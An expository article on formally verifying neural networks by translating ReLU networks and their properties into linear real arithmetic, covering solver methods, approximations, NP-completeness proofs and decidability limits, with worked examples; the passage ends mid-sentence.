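# Verifying AI systems by translating their properties into simpler logics

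## What does it mean to verify an AI system by translating it into a simpler logic?

In computer science, formal verification means proving that a system behaves as required. Someone states a property of the system in a language with exact rules, then proves that it holds for every input in a stated range. Alan Turing gave an early example in 1949, when he proved that a routine for computing factorials always halts and returns the right number. He broke the routine into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined those facts. Chip designers now use formal verification routinely.

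The AI system being verified is usually a trained neural network, a function that maps lists of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor) to other lists of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both verification and neural networks back to Turing, but the two fields had almost no contact until recently. The earliest translation of a network into logical constraints that the book records is by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. Translation has since become a standard method. A program rewrites the network and the property together as a formula in a simple logic, and an algorithm decides the formula, which establishes whether the network has the property.

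### Networks, tests and proofs

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies an activation function to each result. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as the function x ↦ f(A·x + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, the vector b holds the constants and f is the activation function. In a ReLU network, every layer uses either no activation function or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative inputs with zero.

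One of Bollig's examples has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first term adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, so this network computes the maximum of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure but uses less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). On those three tests it looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum function. But for (−5, −5), all three neurons return zero, leaving only the last layer's constant, so the network outputs 0.07 when the maximum is −5.

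A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a region (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). For example, if each pixel in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has a brightness between 0 and 1 and can change by up to 0.1, the region contains infinitely many images over the real numbers. On a computer that stores 256 levels of brightness, each of the 784 pixels still has at least 26 possible values. That makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images, so no test suite can check a noticeable share of them.

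The property that researchers most often try to prove about such a region is local robustness. Fix an input x₀ and a distance ε. A classifier f is locally robust around x₀ if

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is a measure of distance, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, the arrow means "if … then", and class(…) is the label with the highest score. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use a variant in which a small change of the input may change the vector of output scores by at most some small δ. A classifier can meet this condition and still switch labels, because a tiny change in the scores is enough when the top two are almost tied. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the formula covers inputs that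 are in no data set. Local robustness does not require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat is locally robust around every image.

Other properties describe a region of inputs directly, without a central example. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A network takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property, as Albarghouthi states it, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the system's own aircraft is fast.

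### Formulas and decidability

In logic, a formula is an expression that becomes true or false once its variables have values. The formula "x − y > 0 and x ≥ 0" is true when x is 1 and y is 0, so it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one assignment of values makes it true. The formula "x > 1 and x < 0" is unsatisfiable. A formula is valid if it is true under every assignment, which happens exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The method depends on this equivalence because it turns a claim about all inputs into a search for one input that violates the claim.

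Whether an algorithm can carry out the search depends on the logic. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes or no. In verification, a "simpler logic" is one that gives up some expressive power so that an algorithm can decide its formulas. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides satisfiability for all formulas of first-order logic, the general logic of "for all" and "there is". Linear real arithmetic is more restricted. Its variables stand for real numbers, and its formulas may multiply a variable by a constant, add, compare, combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and quantify over the variables, but they may not multiply two variables together. Bollig proves that this logic is decidable.

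### Proof by failed search

The method has three steps. The engineer states the property as a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output; for local robustness, P says that x lies within ε of x₀ and Q says that the label is unchanged. A translator then produces a formula N(x, y) that describes the network, true when y is the output for x, and joins it to the precondition and the negated postcondition:

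P(x) and N(x, y) and not Q(y)

Finally, a solver decides whether this formula is satisfiable. If it is, the satisfying assignment contains a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists and the property holds.

A single neuron is enough to see this at work. Let y = ReLU(2x − 1), let x range from 0 to 1, and let the claim be that y ≤ 1. Write z for the weighted sum 2x − 1. The formula to refute is

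0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and z = 2x − 1 and [(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)] and y > 1

The square brackets contain the translation of ReLU, which has two cases. If z ≤ 0, then y = 0, which contradicts y > 1. If z > 0, then y = 2x − 1, so y > 1 requires x > 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the claim holds for all infinitely many values of x.

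If the claim is instead y ≤ 0.5, tests at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all pass, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. In the formula, the first case still has no solution, but the second now requires only 2x − 1 > 0.5, or x > 0.75. A solver might return x = 0.9, where the neuron's output is 0.8, so the claim is false. A full network can be translated into a formula in the same way, one neuron at a time. Each ReLU has two cases, so the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

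SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers often do this search. They combine a search through the and-or structure of a formula with arithmetic reasoning about its inequalities. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver with built-in support for ReLU constraints and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse.

A "satisfiable" answer is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsatisfiable" one. Anyone can confirm a satisfying assignment by running the network on it, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every input, so a sceptic must either trust the solver or check a proof certificate, which records the case splits and why each case fails. Some papers use the terms the other way round. For example, *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "SAT"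 when the property holds and "UNSAT" when the network violates it.

### What a translation carries back

So far the formula N(x, y) has matched the network exactly. Bollig defines such a translation between two logics as an algorithm that turns each formula of the first into a formula of the second that is true under exactly the same assignments. With an exact translation, an unsatisfiable formula proves that the network has the property being checked, and a satisfying assignment is a real counterexample. The drawback is the growing number of cases.

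An over-approximation avoids much of that work by using a looser description, which allows everything the network can do and possibly more. In the neuron above, z runs from −1 to 1, and over that range the two cases of ReLU can be replaced with three inequalities that need no case distinction: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2. The third is the standard upper bound that Vorobyov and Ilyushin give for a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive. Since z + 1 = 2x, it means y ≤ x, and x is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The proof also holds for the real neuron, because the inequalities allow everything the neuron can do.

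A counterexample to the looser description, however, may not hold for the network itself. For example, the claim that y ≤ 0.4 whenever x ≤ 0.5 is true, because the neuron returns 0 for all those inputs. But the looser description allows x = 0.5 with y = 0.5, so the formula with the negated claim is satisfiable and yields a false counterexample. Running the neuron at x = 0.5 reveals the error in this case. In general, though, a failed proof does not settle whether the claim is true. Liang and colleagues call this an "unknown dilemma", in which the violation may lie in the network's true outputs or only in the error added by the approximation. One remedy is to split the input range and compute new bounds for each part. For x between 0 and 0.5, the sum z is never positive, so the description of the neuron becomes exact and the false counterexample disappears.

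An under-approximation describes only part of what the network can do. Any violation found in it is a violation by the network, but finding none proves nothing about the behaviours left out. For example, if we keep only the case z > 0 of the neuron, the input x = 0.9 still disproves the false claim y ≤ 0.5, but the true claim y ≤ 1 remains unproved until the other case is checked too. Liang and colleagues use this idea in a program that repeatedly follows randomly chosen ReLU cases through the network and checks the resulting piece of the output region against the property. If no piece violates the property, and a final round of sampled inputs finds no violation either, the program reports that the property holds with a certain "confidence level", the share of the sampled outputs that fall within the convex hull of the pieces explored. That number measures how much the search has covered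 and does not prove the property. Ordinary testing is also an under-approximation, about the crudest there is, since it covers only a finite list of inputs and their outputs.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. A verifier built on over-approximation alone is sound but incomplete. When a property is true but the bounds are too loose to show it, the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition of soundness, which also requires every counterexample the algorithm produces to be genuine. A safety argument needs a sound verifier because an unsound one may certify a system that fails. An incomplete verifier only wastes effort on true properties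 it fails to prove.

Practical tools combine these approaches. The procedure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) begins with an attack, a search that uses the network's gradients to move many candidate inputs towards a violation. If the attack finds nothing, the tool computes over-approximate bounds on the output, which may be enough to prove the property. If they aren't, the tool begins the most computationally intensive step, splitting the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until the bounds prove the property on every piece. If time runs out first, the tool returns "inconclusive", even though the method would be complete with unlimited time.

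### Where meaning can be lost

A proof of this kind is about a formula. Three steps separate that formula from the original question about the AI system, and each can go wrong separately.

The first leads from an intention to a specification. An engineer may want a car to recognise a stop sign despite dirt and vandalism, and specify that it must do so whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.1. A sticker on the sign changes some pixels by much more, so a proof of that specification doesn't cover it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. Some intentions, such as that a classifier should recognise dogs, have no formula at all. Albarghouthi thinks specification is harder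 than verification, and that seems right for most uses of neural networks outside narrow control tasks.

The second step replaces the software with a mathematical model. This model usually uses exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work by Jia and Rinard in which networks proved robust over the real numbers may not be robust when the machine's bit-level behaviour is taken into account. Solvers can handle machine arithmetic directly, but this usually takes more computation, so most research treats the arithmetic as exact.

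The third step translates the model into the simpler logic. Both are mathematical objects, so one can prove that the translation preserves meaning, as Bollig does for ReLU networks and linear real arithmetic. If the model contains functions that the logic cannot express, the translation has to over-approximate them. One example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function built from an exponential. The encoding in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* encloses its curve in boxes, so that for any input between 0 and 1 the formula permits every output between 0.5 and 0.73. A property proved with the over-approximation also holds for the model, but a satisfying assignment is only a candidate counterexample, which someone still has to check by running it through the network.

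## How does a neural network become a formula of linear arithmetic?

Any formula built from linear real arithmetic and statements of the form "ReLU network N maps x to y" can be translated into a formula of linear real arithmetic alone that is true in exactly the same cases. Bollig's proof of this is short enough to follow in full. It requires an exact definition of linear real arithmetic, a richer logic whose formulas can also refer to networks, and a rule for rewriting formulas of the richer logic in the simpler one.

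### Linear real arithmetic, with and without networks

Linear real arithmetic has terms, which stand for numbers, and formulas, which are true or false. Bollig gives this grammar, in which a vertical bar separates the permitted forms:

t ::= a·x | b | t + t

φ ::= t ≤ t | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃x. φ

Here x is a variable, while a and b are rational numbers. A term is a constant multiple of a variable, a constant, or a sum of terms. A formula is a comparison of two terms, the negation of a formula (¬), two formulas joined by "or" (∨), or a formula preceded by "there is a real number x such that" (∃x).

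Everything else is shorthand. "And" (∧), "if … then" (⇒) and "for all" (∀) come from the same ingredients; for example, ∀x. φ abbreviates ¬∃x. ¬φ. An equation is a pair of inequalities, and |x| ≤ 5 becomes x ≤ 5 ∧ −x ≤ 5. Even the maximum is expressible, since y = max(x₁, x₂) means

(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂) ∧ x₁ ≤ y ∧ x₂ ≤ y

However, the ban on multiplying two variables excludes some natural specifications. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum, where the energy should never increase over time. Kinetic energy contains the square of the angular velocity, so this requirement has no exact formula in linear real arithmetic.

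The formula ∃x. φ is true if some real number, put in place of x, makes φ true. A variable outside the reach of any quantifier is free, and a formula with no free variables is a sentence, which is true or false outright. The sentence

∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))

is true, because between any two different real numbers lies a third. Without the condition x < y it is false, since no number lies strictly between 3 and 3.

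Bollig's richer logic adds one building block, the formula N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ). It is true when the network N maps the values of the x variables to the values of the y variables. N is always a particular network with known rational weights, so the logic can't express "there is a network such that". The claim that a network computes the maximum of two numbers now takes one line:

∀x₁, x₂, y (N(x₁, x₂) = y ⇒ y = max(x₁, x₂))

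### The translation

For each ReLU network N, the proof constructs a formula φ_N(x, y) of linear real arithmetic that is true exactly when N maps x to y. It begins with a single layer that has m inputs, weights aᵢⱼ and constants bᵢ. If the layer has no activation function, its formula is a list of equations joined by "and", one for each neuron i:

yᵢ = bᵢ + aᵢ₁·x₁ + … + aᵢₘ·xₘ

If the layer uses ReLU, each neuron gets an extra variable z for its weighted sum, followed by the two cases:

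∃z [z = bᵢ + aᵢ₁·x₁ + … + aᵢₘ·xₘ ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ yᵢ = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ yᵢ = z))]

The inputs determine z, and exactly one case applies to each z. In both cases yᵢ equals max(0, z), so the formula is correct for one layer.

Longer networks follow by induction. Suppose φ₁(x, h) correctly describes all layers but the last, where h₁, …, hₖ are the numbers those layers pass on, and φ₂(h, y) describes the last layer. The formula for the whole network is then

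∃h₁, …, hₖ [φ₁(x, h) ∧ φ₂(h, y)]

If the network maps x to y, the hidden values it computes make both halves true. Conversely, if some hidden values make both halves true, they must be the values that the earlier layers produce from x, since φ₁ is correct, and the last layer must turn them into y, since φ₂ is correct. The formula is therefore true exactly when the network maps x to y.

The last step is to replace each occurrence of N(x) = y in any formula of the richer logic with φ_N(x, y). The two are true under the same assignments, so the replacement doesn't change the formula's truth value. Bollig notes that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, fit the same definition if missing connections have weight 0.

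The length of the translated formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, because each weight appears once and each neuron adds one pair of cases. Without the hidden variables, the translator would have to write out each hidden value in full wherever the next layer uses it. With ten neurons per layer, an expression from the first layer would appear ten times in the second layer, a hundred times in the third and a thousand times in the fourth. Even a short formula can be hard to decide, because there are many combinations of cases.

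A network gives exactly one output for each input, so "some y with N(x) = y satisfies Q" and "every y with N(x) = y satisfies Q" have the same truth value. The translator can therefore express "N does not map x to y" without a "for all", by stating that some output z satisfies φ_N(x, z) and differs from y in at least one coordinate.

### Why an algorithm can decide the result

The translation is of little use unless we can decide the formulas it produces. One way to decide them is to remove their quantifiers one at a time. *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic* (Monniaux, 2008) defines quantifier elimination as finding an equivalent formula without quantifiers. Once all the quantifiers are removed from a sentence, it contains no variables, only comparisons between numbers, such as 0 ≤ 3, which a computer can check.

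The formula ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y) is equivalent to x < y. If such a z exists, then x < y, and if x < y, then the midpoint (x + y)/2 is such a z. Replacing the formula with x < y therefore eliminates z. The true sentence from before becomes ∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ x < y), which holds for any x and y. The false version becomes ∀x ∀y (x < y), which can be written without "for all" as ¬∃x ∃y (y ≤ x). Here y has an upper bound but no lower bound, so a suitable y always exists, and the sentence reduces to "not true", which is false.

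*On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) presents the general procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, for both strict and non-strict inequalities. The procedure solves each inequality that contains the variable to be removed for that variable, which gives a lower or an upper bound on it. A suitable value exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, or strictly less if either inequality is strict. The procedure then removes the quantifier and keeps only these comparisons between bounds and the inequalities in which the variable did not appear.

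This method handles inequalities joined by "and". For other formulas, Monniaux first rewrites the part inside the quantifier as alternatives joined by "or", each made up of inequalities joined by "and", and then eliminates the variable from each alternative. Monniaux also rewrites "for all x, F" as "there is no x such that not F", and eliminates nested quantifiers from the inside outwards. In the paper's example, ∀x (x ≥ y ⇒ x ≥ 3) becomes ¬∃x (x ≥ y ∧ x < 3). Eliminating x gives ¬(y < 3), which is y ≥ 3.

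Pairing bounds can produce many inequalities, since five lower and five upper bounds give 25. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes methods that instead replace the variable with the expressions it is compared with. The survey also shows why the choice of real numbers matters. Over the integers, "there is an x with y = 2x" means that y is even, and eliminating x requires a new symbol for divisibility. The midpoint argument also fails over the integers, because no integer lies strictly between 3 and 4.

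Bollig instead proves decidability using Büchi automata. These are machines with finitely many states that read infinite strings and accept a string if they can pass through a final state infinitely often. Each real number becomes a string made of its sign and binary digits, and several numbers sit on parallel tracks with their binary points aligned. One automaton checks, digit by digit, that the number on the third track is the sum of the other two, and records the carry in its state. Others check equality, order and multiplication by a constant. "Or" becomes an automaton that accepts any string either of two automata accepts, "not" becomes one that accepts the strings the original rejects, and "there is an x" becomes one with the track for x erased. Once every track is erased, the sentence is true exactly when the remaining automaton accepts some string, which an algorithm can check.

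Some numbers have two binary expansions, which the automata must treat as equal. For example, 6.5 is both 110.1000… and 110.0111… in binary. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (2022) turns networks directly into such automata. Because the automata read infinite strings, the method keeps the inputs at full precision and does not need to sort them into finitely many classes first. Bollig adds that the automata proof extends easily to formulas that also test whether a number is an integer.

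### The maximum network

Bollig's small network for the maximum is a good test of the translation. Call its hidden values h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂); the output weights are 1, 1 and −1. With the weighted sums written out in place of z, the formula φ_N(x₁, x₂, y) requires that there be numbers h₁, h₂ and h₃ satisfying all four of these lines:

(x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂)

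(x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (x₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = x₂)

(−x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (−x₂ > 0 ∧ h₃ = −x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Three neurons with two cases each give eight combinations. Two of these have the second and third neurons both active, which would require x₂ to be both positive and negative. In the other six, h₂ − h₃ = x₂, because at most one of the two neurons is active. If one is active, the difference equals x₂, and if neither is, both sides are zero.

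If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂, which is the maximum. If x₁ > x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is again the maximum. So all six possible combinations give the right answer, and the conjunction of φ_N and "y is not the maximum" is unsatisfiable.

The network uses two neurons for x₂ because a single ReLU would output zero whenever x₂ was negative. The difference ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always equals x₂. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains how to find the maximum of four numbers by taking the maximum of each of two pairs and then the maximum of the two results. Doing this with Bollig's network takes three copies, with nine ReLU neurons in total. The formula becomes about three times as long, but the number of combinations rises from 8 to 512.

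Suppose next that the first output weight is 0.9 instead of 1. The output doesn't change when x₁ ≤ x₂, so every test with such inputs still passes. When x₁ > x₂, the output is 0.9·(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is less than x₁ by a tenth of the difference between the inputs. The formula for a violation therefore reduces to x₁ > x₂, and any pair of inputs that satisfies it is a counterexample. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the hidden values are 2, 0 and 0, and the output is 1.8 when it should be 2.

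Whether this defect matters depends on the specification. If both inputs lie between 0 and 5 and the property allows an error of up to 0.5, the altered network satisfies it, because the error is a tenth of the gap between the inputs and so is at most 0.5. If the inputs are unbounded, the error can exceed any fixed tolerance.

### Properties that compare two runs

The maximum property concerns a single run of the network, so one input is enough to refute it. Fairness is different. Bollig considers a network that decides whether to grant a loan and should not take gender or ethnicity into account. Let K be the set of features that it may use, and let R(x) be a formula describing the applicants of interest. The property is

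∀x, x′, y, y′ [N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ R(x) ∧ R(x′) ∧ (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K) ⇒ class(y) = class(y′)]

In words, two applicants who agree on every permitted feature receive the same decision. Suppose a lender uses the maximum network and grants a loan when the output is at least 1, and x₂ is a sensitive feature. Applicants (0, 0) and (0, 2) agree on x₁, but their outputs are 0 and 2, so only the second gets the loan. The counterexample is the pair of applicants, since neither decision violates the property by itself. The translator therefore writes φ_N twice, with separate hidden variables for each copy, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons in the formula. Even if the property is proved, decisions may still depend indirectly on a sensitive feature, because a permitted feature such as a postcode may be closely related to it.

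The equation class(y) = class(y′) also needs translating. Bollig's version lists every non-empty set of labels that could share the top score, which means 1,023 sets for ten labels. A shorter formula, with about 200 comparisons, requires each label to have a top score in y exactly when it has one in y′.

Local robustness around a fixed image needs only one copy of the network, because the engineer can compute that image's label beforehand. Bollig also defines a broader version, in which x may be any point of a region R and x′ any point within distance ε of x. Both inputs now vary, so the formula needs two copies. If R is a single connected region, one can move from any point in it to any other in steps shorter than ε. Under this property the label cannot change at any step, so only a classifier that gives all of R one label can satisfy it. The property is useful when R consists of separate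 pieces, such as a finite set of images.

Permutation invariance means that the order of the inputs makes no difference. Bollig's example is a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of the people in a group. The formula in the lecture notes requires that every reordering of the inputs give the same output:

∀x ∃y [N(x_π(1), …, x_π(m)) = y for every reordering π]

This takes two copies of the network for two inputs, but 3,628,800 for ten. Three copies are enough if the formula covers all inputs and compares the original order with the orders produced by swapping the first two inputs and by moving the first input to the end. Combining these two moves repeatedly produces every other order. The maximum network is permutation invariant, but the version with weight 0.9 is not, because it returns 1.8 for (2, 0) and 2 for (0, 2). Comparing these two runs reveals the error without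 specifying that the network should compute the maximum.

Checking monotonicity does not reveal the altered network's error. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never lead to a smaller output. For example, if a network estimates house prices, extra floor space should not lower the estimate. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* again states this as a property of two runs, with x > x′ as the precondition. The altered network returns either x₂ or 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂, and neither falls when an input rises, so the network is monotone even though it computes the maximum incorrectly.

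For equivalence, the two copies come from different networks and share one input:

∀x, y, y′ [N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ R(x) ⇒ class(y) = class(y′)]

If N₂ is much smaller than N₁, a proof of this formula justifies using N₂ in place of N₁ on R. For networks with a single output, the conclusion has to be y = y′. A single score is always the highest, so the formula above would hold for any two such networks. The maximum network and its altered version have equal outputs on the region x₁ ≤ x₂, and so are equivalent there, but not on the whole plane.

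Requiring two networks to agree on every possible input is usually too strict. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out that most combinations of pixels are noise, and nobody cares how a network labels them. The book suggests taking an image from a finite set S, making two slightly brighter or darker variants of it, and requiring the first network's label for one variant to match the second network's label for the other. Because the two variants change independently, the labels always match only if each network gives a single label to all variants of the image. The formula therefore requires both networks to be locally robust around every image in S, as well as to agree there.

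## How hard is the resulting decision problem, and where does decidability end?

The formula for a ReLU network is about as long as the network itself, and an algorithm can always decide it. The difficulty depends on the quantifiers in the property. Local robustness, fairness, monotonicity and equivalence fail exactly when some input, or some pair of inputs, violates them, so a formula describing a violation uses only "there is" quantifiers. Bollig calls such formulas existential and proves that deciding whether they are satisfiable is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

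A problem, meaning a class of yes-or-no questions, is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

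### The certificate for a violation

Katz and colleagues first claimed that ReLU verification is NP-complete in the 2017 paper that introduced *Reluplex*. To show membership in NP, they used the violating input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, objected that the input is a list of real numbers, so the proof needs a bound on the length of its representation. Their journal article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), gives the repair in full. Its certificate lists the active case, z ≤ 0 or z > 0, for each ReLU neuron. Once the cases are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming solves those in polynomial time. It also follows that if a violating input exists, there is one of polynomial length, so the original certificate works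 too. If the specification contains "or", the certificate also records which alternative holds.

This proof shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. A network with k of them has at most 2ᵏ combinations of cases, and each combination can be checked with one linear program. If k stays below a fixed bound, the total time is polynomial however many inputs the network has. If k is zero, the network is a single map A·x + b, and one linear program is enough to check a specification made of linear inequalities joined by "and".

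The easy case depends on knowing the weights exactly. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the weights may vary within small intervals, for instance because of imprecise hardware. Verification is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that translate into asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. This class is at least as hard as NP. The result holds even without activation functions and for arbitrarily tight tolerances. When the weights of two successive layers are both unknown, the output contains products of unknowns, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

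### Building a logic puzzle into a network

To show that ReLU verification is as hard as anything in NP, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three entries each. Bollig's example is

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄)

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it replaces x with 1 − x wherever the variable is negated. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the resulting values for one clause, the network computes

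1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

When all three values are 0, this is 1 − 1 = 0. When at least one is 1, the ReLU receives zero or less and the result is 1. The network then adds up the clause values. It returns 3 for the input (0, 1, 1, 0), so this assignment satisfies the formula. It returns 2 for (0, 1, 0, 0), because the last clause fails.

However, a network accepts any real number as an input. If every input is 0.5, every entry is worth 0.5 whether or not it is negated, the three entries of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause gets the value 1. This input would "satisfy" every 3SAT formula, including those that have no solution. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot exclude it, since inequalities that hold at both 0 and 1 also hold halfway between. The network therefore computes a second quantity for each input r:

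ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

The first two terms add up to the distance between r and 0.5, so the test value is zero exactly when r is 0 or 1. The specification requires every test value to be 0 and the clause total to equal the number of clauses. An input can meet this specification if and only if the 3SAT formula is satisfiable. A formula with four variables and three clauses needs only 11 ReLU neurons, and the network grows in proportion to the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

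Katz and colleagues had used a different test, ReLU(ε − r) + ReLU(r + ε − 1) for a small ε, and accepted an input if the result lay between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that every r between 0 and 1 passes this test. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both terms are zero, so the input with 0.5 everywhere passes and every formula comes out as satisfiable under the reduction. Nobody had doubted the theorem itself, and Katz and colleagues repaired this part in an extended version of their article in 2021. The test given above is Sälzer and Lange's alternative.

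### Small networks are already hard

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even without deep networks or peculiar weights. For n variables and inputs between 0 and 1, they build a network with one hidden layer and one output. It adds up the distances of the inputs from 0.5 and subtracts ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) for every clause. The distances add up to at most n/2, and reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The subtracted part is zero only if every clause holds. The output can therefore equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In a separate construction, all weights and constants come from three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

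Restricting verification to a small input region does not make it easier in the worst case either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an upper bound on the output of a network with one hidden layer remains hard for every input region that contains an open set, including the regions used for local robustness. A network can rescale its inputs, so a hard instance can fit in a region of any size.

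Having few inputs helps if the network is also shallow. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU changes case along a straight line. A thousand lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 pieces, so at most that many of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases can occur. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this geometry to give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons when everything else is fixed. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs, which makes the bound useless for an image with 784 pixels. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth if the exponential time hypothesis (roughly, that 3SAT needs exponential time) holds. In deep networks, deciding whether the output takes every real value is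 NP-hard even with two inputs.

### Alternating quantifiers

Some properties ask for more than the absence of a violating input. Bollig's example is surjectivity, the property that every output is reachable:

∀y₁, y₂ ∃x₁, x₂ N(x₁, x₂) = (y₁, y₂)

A violation is now an output that no input produces. Even if that output is given, checking the claim means ruling out every input, which is itself a verification problem. The certificate argument above therefore no longer applies. The formula for permutation invariance also begins with "for all x there is a y", but the network determines y, so the alternation is only apparent.

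The 3SAT translation shows why genuine alternation between quantifiers adds difficulty. Suppose the puzzle is to decide whether, for all truth values of X₁ and X₂, there are truth values of X₃ and X₄ that satisfy the clauses. The same network expresses this puzzle if the formula about it has the same quantifiers and restricts each input to 0 or 1. Puzzles with a fixed number of alternations make up the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with NP, and most computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below. In 2022 Sälzer and Lange left open whether network questions match these levels exactly. With no limit on alternation, linear real arithmetic is still decidable, but the best bound that Bollig reports for the automata in the decision procedure is doubly exponential, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5.

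### Smooth activations and Tarski's problem

All these questions have algorithms, even if slow ones. For networks with smooth activation functions, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists. The sigmoid is σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), so the statement "y is the sigmoid of z" becomes

y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ

For the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped function, the corresponding equation is y·(e²ᶻ + 1) = e²ᶻ − 1. Both equations multiply variables and use the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable, but nobody knows whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added. This question has been open since the 1950s and is known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

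So an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The translation back has to rebuild the exponential function and multiplication out of statements about networks. Bollig gives the steps:

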